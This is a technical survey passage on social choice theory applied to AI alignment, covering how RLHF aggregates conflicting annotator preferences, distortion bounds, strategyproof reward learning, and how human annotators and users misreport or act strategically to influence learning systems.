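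Hollender and Kraiczy also find conditions under which weighted-sum rewards always respect unanimity. At least two annotators must want different things, and the comparisons must cover every direction in the space of features evenly, with the two answers in each comparison always the same distance apart. Developers can equalise the distances by rescaling, but may need to reweight their data or collect more to cover all the directions. Even then, the fitted reward may contradict a majority, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. With two groups, strict majority rule would switch the model entirely from one group's priorities to the other's if the first group's share fell from 51 to 49 per cent, and a compromise may be better.

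Sometimes the features make it impossible for a weighted sum to match a preference that everyone shares. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three answers and a single feature, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can rank the answers only in ascending or descending order of that feature, so it cannot put the middle one first, even if everybody likes it best.

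Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a separate correction to each answer's score. They search for the smallest corrections that make the scores respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. The corrections are unknown for new answers, so only the weighted sum is usable afterwards. Their second method also penalises the weighted sum for the comparisons it gets wrong without the corrections.

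Nasipuri and colleagues tested the new method on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to agree on. In each case, five people had ranked four statements. With 500 such cases at a time, a standard Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.24 per cent of unanimous preferences, and the new method reversed 0.44 per cent. Of the remaining majority preferences, the standard fit reversed 22.71 per cent and the new method 1.72 per cent. They counted these reversals on the same comparisons they had used for fitting, so the results don't show how well either model would rank new statements.

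Richer features can also reveal conflicts that a simpler model hides. Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and the other from inconsistencies, such as cycles, that no scores can fit. In their experiments on ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the first part shrank as they added features and the second grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. In principle, though, a perfectly trained richer model can't have a higher total error than a cruder one, because it can always give equal scores to answers that the cruder one can't tell apart.

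### Mixtures of answers

With cyclic preferences, any single answer a system gives will lose to some other answer in a majority vote. A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of choosing would beat it on average. The average counts each comparison between two answers as the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea and Peter Fishburn developed it.

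In the cycle with three equal groups, always giving A is a poor choice because two-thirds of people would prefer C. Always giving B or C has the same problem. If the system gives each answer a third of the time, no single answer has an advantage over this mix, because each one beats one of the three, loses to another and ties with itself.

When the majorities in a three-way cycle differ in size, the maximal lottery gives the options unequal probabilities. Suppose 60 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 70 per cent prefer C to A. The maximal lottery then picks B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each. B gets the largest share because it beats C, which has the largest majority in the cycle, over A.

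*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, without scoring each answer separately, so its predictions can form a cycle. They treat training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone. For one prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery. For open-ended text, developers approximate the equilibrium by training a system against versions of itself.

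According to Halpern and colleagues, this method also has the best possible worst-case guarantee on lost welfare, up to small terms, when each annotator contributes one Bradley–Terry comparison. Exact copies don't affect the outcome, but near-copies can change the lottery however close they are, because even a tiny difference can decide everyone's vote.

A mixture also doesn't give minorities a proportional share. In the 70–30 example, A beats every other answer by a majority, so the maximal lottery always gives A, even though 30 per cent of people like it least. The result would be the same if that minority were 49 per cent.

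### Separate models for separate groups

Developers can also avoid pooling. Many proposals divide annotators into groups by background or by the pattern of their choices, and train a reward model for each group. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Daniel Halpern and three co-authors skip the grouping and look for a small set of reward models that reproduces the share of people who prefer each answer. No single set of scores can reproduce all three shares in the 70–30 example exactly, but two models can if one ranks A over B over C with a weight of 0.7 and the other ranks B over C over A with a weight of 0.3.

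The models in such a set need not correspond to real groups. If people split evenly on every pair of options, the ranking A over B over C combined with its reverse fits the data, and so does B over C over A combined with its reverse. It is therefore still hard to find out which types of people exist.

A system with several reward models can show the user several answers, write a statement that draws on all of them, pick one model at random, or use the model that best matches what the user says they want. More personalised methods treat each user's preferences as a blend of a few shared reward models and estimate the blend from a handful of choices, because hardly anyone provides enough data to train their own model. In the 70–30 example, a system that recognised the two groups could give everyone their first choice by giving A to one group and B to the other.

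Shirali and colleagues note that training and storing separate models is expensive, and that a single policy is necessary when the system can't tell what type of user it is serving. They add that a shared standard may matter more than individual taste on questions of truth or safety. If someone wanted their medical misconceptions confirmed, a system that accurately learned that preference would give them worse advice. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and note that some researchers want to limit it. Developers would then have to decide which questions the limits cover, which people also disagree about.

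## Strength of preference and comparisons between people

When one answer has to serve everyone, many economists and AI researchers would choose the one with the highest total welfare. This total can reflect how strongly people feel, which win rates often don't show. But adding people's utilities requires a common scale, which people's choices don't provide.

Suppose Anna and Omar have to share one dish. Anna's utility is 3 for soup and 0 for pie, and Omar's is 0 for soup and 2 for pie. Soup has the higher total, by 3 to 2. Now multiply Omar's utilities by ten. He still prefers pie and makes the same choice between any two gambles, because the unit of his utility scale is a convention. But pie now has the higher total, by 20 to 3. Neither person's choices show which calculation is right.

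The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could settle how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. In 1938 he retold a story about an official in India who explained to a high-caste Brahmin that utilitarians count everyone's happiness equally. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the reply, but he saw no scientific way to refute it. He concluded that the case for treating people's capacities for satisfaction as equal rests more on ethics than on science.

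People make such comparisons every day, and few would doubt that a migraine is worse for one person than a mild itch is for another. The economist John Harsanyi held that we make them by imagining ourselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes, assuming that human minds work in similar ways. Like Lewis's principle of charity, this assumption is reasonable, but we cannot confirm it from choices alone.

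### Harsanyi's theorem and Sen's objection

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to justify adding utilities. It assumes that each person's preferences between gambles obey expected utility theory, and that the ranking used to judge what is best for the group does too. It also assumes that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the group ranking treats them as equally good. The group's utility W must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from an added constant:

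W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

To see why, suppose outcome X gives Anna and Omar utilities of 4 and 0, Y gives them 0 and 2, and Z gives them 2 and 1. A coin toss between X and Y also gives them 2 and 1 on average, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z, and the two must be tied in the group ranking. By expected utility theory, the toss is worth the average of W(X) and W(Y), so W(Z) must equal that average. When this holds for all such cases, W is a weighted sum of their utilities.

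The theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying Omar's utilities by ten and dividing his weight by ten gives the same W, so someone still has to decide how much his utilities count.

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's sum need not measure welfare, because the utilities in the theorem represent choices between gambles. If people are cautious and judge a gamble by the average of the square root of their welfare, an economist who studied their choices would recover the square roots rather than welfare itself.

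| | Anna's welfare | Omar's welfare | Total welfare | Total of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 25 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Option B | 9 | 9 | 18 | 6 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum favours B, but A has more total welfare. Harsanyi replied that the risks a person will take to get something show how important it is to them, so the utilities recovered from gambles measure strength of preference. The dispute depends on whether welfare has a scale independent of attitudes to risk. If it doesn't, only the order of the welfare figures in the table is meaningful. Sen is right that the theorem does not settle this, because its assumptions are only about preferences.

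In 1967, Peter Diamond challenged a different assumption, that the group ranking should obey expected utility theory. If two patients need the same kidney equally, tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving it to one of them. But if the two outcomes are equally good in the group ranking, expected utility theory implies that the coin toss is no better than giving the kidney directly to either patient.

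### The same average from different data, and different averages from the same data

Comparison data puts different people's strength of preference on a common scale only by assumption. If every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same amount of noise, a given win rate means the same score gap for everyone. But an annotator who has strong preferences and answers carelessly will look like one with weak preferences.

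Even if the assumption is true, pooled comparisons aren't enough to work out the average gap between two answers' scores. In one hypothetical population, everyone scores answer 1 higher than answer 2 by 0.41. In another, 70 per cent score it higher by 1.79 and 30 per cent score it lower by 10. Answer 1 wins 60 per cent of comparisons in both, but the average gap is 0.41 in the first and about −1.75 in the second. Total welfare is therefore higher with answer 1 in the first population and with answer 2 in the second.

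The problem also arises with gaps less extreme than −10. If the minority's gap is −4, the average gap is slightly positive and answer 1 wins 60.5 per cent of comparisons. If it is −5, the average is negative and answer 1 wins 60.2 per cent. The change from −4 to −5 reverses the welfare ranking but barely affects the data, because people with a gap of −4 already choose answer 2 about 98 per cent of the time.

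Halpern and colleagues state the general result that pooled choices reliably identify the option with the higher average utility only if the link between a person's utility gap and their chance of choosing an option is linear. With a linear link, each person chooses answer 1 with probability 1/2 + c × gap, where c is a constant, so the share choosing it is 1/2 + c × the average gap. With a curved link, the share also depends on how the gaps vary between people. A linear link can't hold for large gaps, since it would give probabilities above 1 or below 0.

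Shirali and colleagues prove a related result for any continuous link by adding indifferent people. Suppose 1 per cent of a population has a gap of 41 and everyone else has a gap of 0. The average is again 0.41, but answer 1 wins only 50.5 per cent of comparisons. Shrinking the interested group and enlarging its gap in proportion brings the data as close to coin tosses as we like without changing the average. Therefore, if the number of comparisons depends only on the average scores, no method can guarantee to rank the answers better than guessing would.

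Asking the same people a fixed number of times doesn't always solve this. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* shows that two populations' choice probabilities can have the same average, the same average square, and so on up to any chosen power. Another approach is to assume more about how people differ. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) presents a method meant to recover average utility when each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. If the answers are varied enough, it can recover the direction of the average weights but not their size. Such a method needs some restriction on the population. For example, if people's gaps are spread symmetrically around their average, the majority always favours the answer with the higher average utility. The 70–30 population above doesn't meet this condition.

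Other ways of combining utilities need even more information. Suppose Anna's utilities for answers A and B are 1 and 3, and Omar's are 2 and 0.5. A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person picks A, because the lower utility is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. Adding 5 to both of Omar's utilities changes none of his choices, but the rule now picks B. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums avoid depending on where each person's zero is set, which comparisons can't reveal. This doesn't show that adding utilities is fair. They favour equal weights but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more.

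### How much welfare a rule can lose

A rule that can't always find the best answer might still find a good one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far a rule can fall short by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the rule achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the rule achieves half the best achievable average utility. They assume that everyone's utility for every answer lies between 0 and 1, and that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with score gaps equal to η times their utility gaps. The larger η is, the more likely people are to choose the answer with higher utility.

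Suppose that η is 5 and that about 2.5 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer. Everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.01 from every other answer. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong, but each of its members moves A's win rate only about 39 times as far as a member of the majority does, because choice probabilities level off as they approach 100 per cent. The majority is also about 39 times as large, so the two effects cancel and A splits 50–50 with every other answer. The other answers split 50–50 with each other because everyone values them equally. A's average utility is about 0.025, which is 2.5 times the others' average of about 0.010. But if each person makes only one comparison, no rule can use the data to identify A more often than chance would.

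Gölz and colleagues use populations like this to prove that no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many answers and each person makes one comparison, however many people take part. If people make two or more comparisons each, the bound still covers a wide class of rules, including Borda's rule and maximal lotteries. More elaborate rules might do better by tracking which answers came from the same person.

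The standard method, RLHF, follows Borda's rule if developers don't penalise drift from the system's earlier behaviour. Its distortion is then at most the square of D(η). For large η, the distortion is at least about η, which is twice the unavoidable loss.

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
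| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case gets worse as people choose more accurately. When η is small, choices are noisy but the link is almost linear, so a large enough sample gives quite a good estimate of average utility. When η is large, people nearly always choose what they prefer, so their choices reveal the order of their preferences but not the strength.

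Limiting drift can make RLHF much worse. Suppose η is 5 and there are three possible answers, A, B and C. Three per cent of people get a utility of 1 from B and nothing from A or C. The rest get 1 from C, 0.2 from A and nothing from B. C appears in the comparisons about 150 times as often as A or B, so the scores of A and B depend mostly on how they do against C. B wins 3.6 per cent of those comparisons and A wins 3.2 per cent, so B gets the higher score. If the original system almost never gives C and can't drift far, training can only favour A or B, and it favours B. B's average utility is 0.03, while A's is 0.19. In a similar example with η = 10 and a suitably small minority, A's average utility is about 500 times B's. Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with η. If developers don't draw the two answers in each comparison independently, the loss has no upper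 limit even for a fixed η.

Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, D(η), with or without a limit on drift. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average, so that policy wins at least half its comparisons against the one with the highest welfare. For utilities between 0 and 1, a straight-line bound on the choice curve gives

P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ η × (u(x)/4 − k·u(y))

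where P(x over y) is the chance that a person with utilities u chooses x over y, k = (P₁ − 1/2)/η, and P₁ is the chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0. Let x come from the Nash policy and y from the best one. The left side is then at least zero on average, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4k) times that of the Nash policy, and 1/(4k) equals D(η). This is a guarantee about the worst case, and does not show that Nash learning produces more welfare than RLHF in a typical population.

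The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to many overlapping groups at once by letting a system give different answers to members of different groups. A user who belongs to several groups still gets a single policy. Each group's distortion approaches D(η) at worst, and approaches 1 if its members share a favourite answer that the system is allowed to give. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning.

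### What the 0-to-1 scale assumes

All these bounds place everyone's utility between 0 and 1. Earlier work on distortion often rescales each person's utilities so that they add up to 1, or so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. Someone who hardly cares about the outcome may then count as much as someone who cares a great deal. Rescaling can be defended as giving people an equal say, but it doesn't measure their welfare. Gölz and colleagues assume only the limits of the scale, so the majority in the first example can have utilities that differ by just 0.01.

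Even so, the limits have moral consequences. Suppose Mei wants a shorter recipe and Tom wants the correct dose of a medicine, and both choose the answer they want 99.3 per cent of the time. With η = 5, the model gives each of them a utility gap of 1, the largest it allows. Tom's life may depend on the answer, but his stake can't count for more than Mei's, because the model measures welfare by how consistently a person chooses.

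The zero point matters too, because distortion is a ratio. In the example where A was 2.5 times as good as the other answers, we could add 0.5 to all the majority's utilities. Every utility would still lie between 0 and 1, and nobody's choices would change. But A's average would be about 0.512 and the others' about 0.497, so A would be only 3 per cent better. A distortion of 2.5 is alarming if zero means an answer is worthless, but much less so if everyone is already well served. The scale also cannot represent answers that leave someone worse off than zero.

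### Measuring how much people care

Comparisons omit information about strength of preference even when only one person's preferences matter. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes a developer choosing between two language models. The first corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the second makes small improvements on two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the developer may care far more about the medical error. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only "better" and "worse" labels can always select the model the developer prefers. Repeating each comparison would not solve this, because annotators may prefer a response that fixes a spelling mistake as consistently as one that fixes a dangerous error.

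The simplest way to ask how strongly people prefer an option is to have them rate it. But a 5 is not necessarily worth five times as much as a 1, and the step from 1 to 2 may differ from the step from 4 to 5. At best, ratings show how one person compares the options. The coffee test uses ratings as a measure of welfare. This assumes that two people who give a coffee the same rating benefit equally from it, but one of them may just rate more generously.

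Willingness to pay has a more meaningful unit. Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. Annotators said these judgements took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than ordinary labelling. In one test, each annotator also chose between two complete models that differed on three prompts. Training on the amounts annotators said they would pay selected the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for training on ordinary labels.

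Full training gave more mixed results. Systems trained on the two kinds of label produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 per cent). The payment-trained system did better when the researchers gave more weight to cases with higher payments (56.7 against 52.8 per cent), but worse on questions of style. The method should produce this pattern if the payments reflect importance. But the payments were hypothetical, and people may name sums they would not pay.

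Amounts of money can be compared between people, but the same amount may improve one person's welfare more than another's. If a rich annotator offers $10 and a poor one offers $2, the poor one may care more. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. They justify this by proving that rescaling a utility function leaves the preference it represents unchanged. This holds for one person's preference, but rescaling Omar's utilities changed which dish he and Anna should share. Dividing by the standard deviation removes some of the effect of wealth, but also any real difference in how much annotators care overall. Whitfill and Slocum can largely avoid this problem because they aim to satisfy only the developer's preference and do not claim to combine the preferences of a population.

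They also tested direct numerical feedback in a simulation, where a reward model supplied the exact difference in value between two answers. A system trained on these differences reached a higher average reward after 2,000 training steps than one trained on ordinary labels did after 14,000. This shows how useful accurate measurements of preference strength could be, but real annotators can't determine such exact numbers by introspection.

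Response times can be recorded without asking annotators an extra question. Halpern and colleagues note that the time an annotator takes over a comparison can carry information about strength of preference that the label omits. People often decide faster when one option is clearly better to them, so a quick choice may indicate a large gap. But people can also choose quickly because the answers are short to read, out of habit, or because they aren't paying attention. Mei's times on similar questions can help rank the strength of her own preferences, but comparing her times with Tom's requires assuming that people who care equally take equally long. Adjusting for each person's usual speed would correct for slow readers, but it would also make someone who cares strongly about every question look like someone who cares moderately about all of them.

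Whitfill and Slocum suggest using choices between lotteries in future work. Such choices measure strength of preference on the scale Harsanyi used, so Sen's objection about attitudes to risk applies to them. Lottery choices also compare only one person's own options. If researchers set Anna's favourite answer to 1 and her least favourite to 0, the scale is the same however much she cares about the difference.

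## People who answer in order to influence the result

People who know how others will use their answers may choose those answers to influence the result. For example, if developers give more weight to people who say they care more, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. The methods described so far instead treat an answer as evidence of what a person wants, subject to noise or error.

An annotator who wants short answers might mark a good medium-length answer as bad to push the system further towards short ones. This breaks the assumption that labels follow the annotator's own scores. Someone showing a robot how to cross a garden might walk on the lawn just to show that the grass is safe, which breaks the assumption that people act only to get the reward. A listener might skip a song they like because they don't want fifty more like it. This breaks the assumption that their reaction depends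 on the song and not on the algorithm that recommended it.

### Why voting rules invite misreporting

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. Borda's rule, which a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons implicitly follows, is not strategyproof. Suppose Mei ranks four answers A over B over C over D, while Tom and Omar both rank them B over A over C over D. Borda's rule gives the answers in each ranking 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from first to last, so B wins with 8 points to A's 7. If Mei instead reports A over C over D over B, B gets only 6 points and A wins. If Tom and Omar respond by moving A to last place, B and C tie with 6 points each, although all three people actually rank C third. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits Siththaranjan and his co-authors with showing that annotators in RLHF can have the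 same incentive to misreport.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that changing the voting rule does not solve the problem. Their theorem covers any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, works for every combination of rankings, and lets at least three options win. If such a rule is strategyproof, it has a dictator, a person whose favorite among the possible winners always wins. Like Arrow's theorem, it rules out a combination of reasonable conditions, but it concerns incentives rather than the consistency of a collective ranking.

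Adding chance to the rule helps only a little. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on one person's ranking or can only choose between two fixed options. For example, developers could pick an annotator at random and use their favourite answer, but the result would then not depend on the other annotators' answers.

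Restricting the preferences people can have helps more, as it did with majority cycles. If everyone has an ideal length for an answer and prefers lengths nearer to it, choosing the median ideal is strategyproof. With ideals of 100, 200 and 400 words, the median is 200. The person who wants 100 words can't lower the median by claiming to want none, and would raise it by claiming to want more than 200. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the person who wants 400.

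People can also exaggerate how sure they are. In the model in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), an annotator's influence on a comparison depends on how far their chance of choosing an answer is from 50 per cent. An honest annotator who chooses an answer 73 per cent of the time pulls the result by 23 percentage points, and one who pretends to be certain pulls it by 50. The paper proves that claiming a stronger preference always does better, so there is no best report. If annotators' choices involve no randomness, they all pull by 50 points already and gain nothing by exaggerating. RLHF then amounts to a separate vote on each issue, which is strategyproof.

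### Strategyproof RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who disagree and care about what the trained system does. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each annotator labels a fixed set of pairs. Honest annotators choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with their own weights, while strategic annotators use the same formula with other weights that they pick.

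One existing method, MaxMin-RLHF, chooses the policy that maximizes the reward of the worst-off annotator. Suppose annotator 1 has weights (1, 0), so only the first feature matters to them, and annotator 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2). Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has features (3/4, 0).

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, honest weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Annotator 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
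| Annotator 2, honest weights (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Lower reward if annotator 1 is honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Lower reward if annotator 1 misreports | 0 | 3/8 |

If both annotators are honest, the method picks a and each gets 1/2. Annotator 1 is indifferent to the second feature but does better by pretending to dislike it. Answer a then seems worthless to annotator 1, so the method picks b and annotator 1 gets 3/4. Any report in which a is worth less than 3/8 and b is worth at least 3/8 has the same effect.

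This calculation assumes that the system always gives the same answer. If it can mix the two answers, the weights (1, −1) get annotator 1 answer b only four times in seven, because the method balances the two reported rewards. The milder false weights (1/2, −1/2) get them b every time. These weights make b seem worth only 3/8 to annotator 1, so the method helps them by giving b as often as possible.

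Misreporting can also make a method that maximises total reward choose the wrong answer, and the other annotators can lose far more than the liar gains. Suppose ten annotators each get 0.99 from answer a and nothing from b, while an eleventh gets nothing from a and 0.01 from b. Answer b also has one unit of a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator claims to weight this feature at 10, b seems to be worth about 10 in total and a only 9.9. The system switches to b, and the true total falls from 9.9 to 0.01.

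Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method, one that prevents all such manipulation, can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare when there are k annotators. They build RLHF problems in which each annotator values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and the rest at almost nothing. Any strategyproof method for these problems would yield a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must either follow one annotator or choose between at most two answers. Suppose it follows the first of ten annotators, and the other nine all favour the answer that the first ranks second. That answer is worth almost 10 in total, but the method picks the first annotator's favourite, which is worth 1. A method limited to two answers does badly when nobody values either of them. The 1/k limit also holds for methods that use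 chance.

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by restricting the problem and allowing a small incentive to misreport. Their method, the pessimistic median, has three steps.

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately, with a range of plausible values around each estimate.
2. Take the median weight on each feature across annotators. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a set of possible medians.
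3. Score each policy by the lowest reward it would earn under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

They assume that developers can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. If the weights are known exactly, the best policy turns each feature up or down as far as possible, depending only on the sign of its median weight. Suppose three annotators give length weights of −1, 2 and 3. The median is 2, so the system gives the longest answers it can. The first annotator can't change this by claiming a weight of −100, because the median stays at 2, and claiming a positive weight wouldn't help either. Annotators therefore never gain by misreporting their weights.

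With limited data, errors in the estimates can give someone a reason to misreport. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most an annotator can gain is

κ·√(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons give less information about the policies that could result. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The comparisons have to be informative about every possible policy, and not just the best one, because a false report could lead to any of them.

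If annotators are honest, or follow any other strategy that is never worse than the alternatives, the average welfare falls short of the best achievable by at most about

√(d/k) + κ*·k·√(d/n)

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. Adding annotators shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, so the number of comparisons per annotator has to grow faster than the square of the number of annotators.

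The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as the number of annotators grows. As with majority votes, this can fail unless the annotators' weights are spread symmetrically. If 60 per cent of annotators give length a weight of 1 and 40 per cent give it −3, the average is −0.6 but the median is 1, however many annotators there are. The method would then make answers longer when shorter ones would bring more welfare. The assumption that developers can adjust features independently is also demanding, since it is hard to make an answer much shorter without leaving something out.

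### Paying for honest answers

Payments can also change people's incentives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reviews payment schemes for feedback. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, people say how much money each result is worth to them, and each pays for the loss their report causes others. Suppose getting soup instead of pie is worth $3 to Anna, and getting pie instead of soup is worth $2 to Omar. The mechanism picks soup and charges Anna $2. If Omar claimed that pie was worth $4 to him, he would get it but pay $3, more than the $2 it is worth to him. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it requires people to value results in money and gives more influence to those who can pay more. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because payments are often impractical.

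Platforms that pay annotators can instead check some of their work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes how platforms often use audited "gold" items to screen workers, weight their labels and award bonuses. The platform has to know the right answer to these items, which is possible for a question of fact, but there is no right answer to whether Mei prefers a short summary.

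Gold items become expensive when workers can see good AI suggestions, a problem the paper credits to Bastani and Cachon (2025). Suppose a worker who checks each item is always right, and one who copies the AI's suggestion is right 80 per cent of the time. Checking then raises the chance of a bonus by 20 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least five times the cost of the effort. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the bonus must be at least a hundred times the cost.

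Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports correlate with those of others, so it does not need a known answer. A simple version pays two people based on how often they agree on the same question minus how often their answers to different questions match. Two workers who always choose the first answer shown would match every time in both cases, so they would earn nothing.

This works less well for matters of taste. Suppose Mei always prefers the shorter answer and the worker paired with her always prefers the longer, with the order of the answers randomised. If both are honest, their answers never match on the same question and match half the time on different questions, so Mei's score is −0.5. If she pretends to prefer longer answers, her score rises to 0.5. The Bayesian truth serum, another method for questions without known answers, asks people to predict the group's answers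 and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. It works only if people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think.

Even where peer prediction works, honesty usually maximizes only a person's average score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out that platforms often prefer payments that aren't proportional to the score, and that people may not value money proportionally. For example, if only scores above 80 earn a bonus, someone might prefer a risky strategy with a lower average. They therefore require honesty to give at least as good a chance as any other strategy of exceeding any given score. They find that no existing mechanism meets this standard without strong assumptions, and propose one that provably does when there are two possible answers.

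*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers workers who give feedback repeatedly, and aims to reward honesty with more influence or payment in the long run. Such incentives are hard to apply to ordinary users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues that developers can't use contracts, performance tests or gold questions with anonymous users. It instead uses the performance gap between models to decide how much weight to give a user's labels, which might make a user with unusual tastes look careless.

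### Acting in order to teach

People who want a system to understand them may still behave in ways that mislead it. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two co-authors modelled this situation as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. Since the person benefits when the robot learns, their best action may be one that informs the robot rather than the one that earns the most immediate reward.

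*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and is learning whether it may also walk on grass. A literal person, who isn't trying to teach, takes either route equally often if both are allowed. A teacher always walks on the grass if it is allowed, to show the robot that it is. Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that grass is allowed, and then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it lowers that chance to one in three. If it assumes the person is teaching, it concludes that grass is forbidden, which is wrong if grass is allowed and the person just happened to take the pavement.

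Milli and Dragan prove that it is safer to wrongly assume a person is literal than to wrongly assume they are teaching. Let U be the payoff the person and robot share. Then

U(teacher, expects teaching) ≥ U(teacher, expects literal) ≥ U(literal, expects literal) ≥ U(literal, expects teaching)

where the first entry is how the person behaves and the second is what the robot assumes. The first inequality holds because a robot that expects teaching responds to a teacher as well as possible. The second holds because teaching improves on literal behaviour when the robot takes it literally, and the third because a robot that expects literal behaviour responds to it as well as possible.

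They tested this on demonstrations by 60 people recruited online for an earlier study. The participants moved across a grid with tiles of three colours, each of which could be safe or lose them points. Half earned points only for their own moves. The others, the teachers, also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their demonstration, and they tended to visit several safe colours and loop over them. As predicted, treating people who played only for their own points as teachers led to significantly worse guesses about the rewards than treating teachers as if they played only for their own points.

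More surprisingly, the robot that expected literal behaviour also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people vary. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations, this much variation reduced accuracy to 90 per cent for the robot that expected teaching and hardly affected the other robot, but this did not explain the whole result. A mixed model predicted people's moves better but didn't improve the robot's guesses about their rewards.

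### Listeners and voters

Users of recommendation systems can also choose what to watch in order to influence later recommendations. Suppose someone would get 2 units of enjoyment from a cat video but believes that watching it would fill their next ten recommendations with cat videos worth 1 unit each, instead of other videos worth 1.5. Watching would gain them 2 units now but lose them 5 later, so they skip it. A platform that assumes people skip only what they don't enjoy will infer that they dislike cat videos.

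In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do this. They recruited 750 people to use a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing. In fact, the player chose songs at random throughout. Participants told about likes and dislikes liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time.

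Half the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others thought the study was about the public's taste. Those who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. They also used the player's other controls more, although nobody had told them these mattered, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

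These results show that listeners can behave differently with the same songs depending on what they believe about the algorithm. They don't show that listeners lied, because someone who presses "like" more often may just be expressing a real preference more clearly. Contrary to what one might have predicted, expecting recommendations didn't strengthen the effect of being told what the algorithm tracked. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they definitely tried to influence the platforms they used. Some ignored content they liked, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

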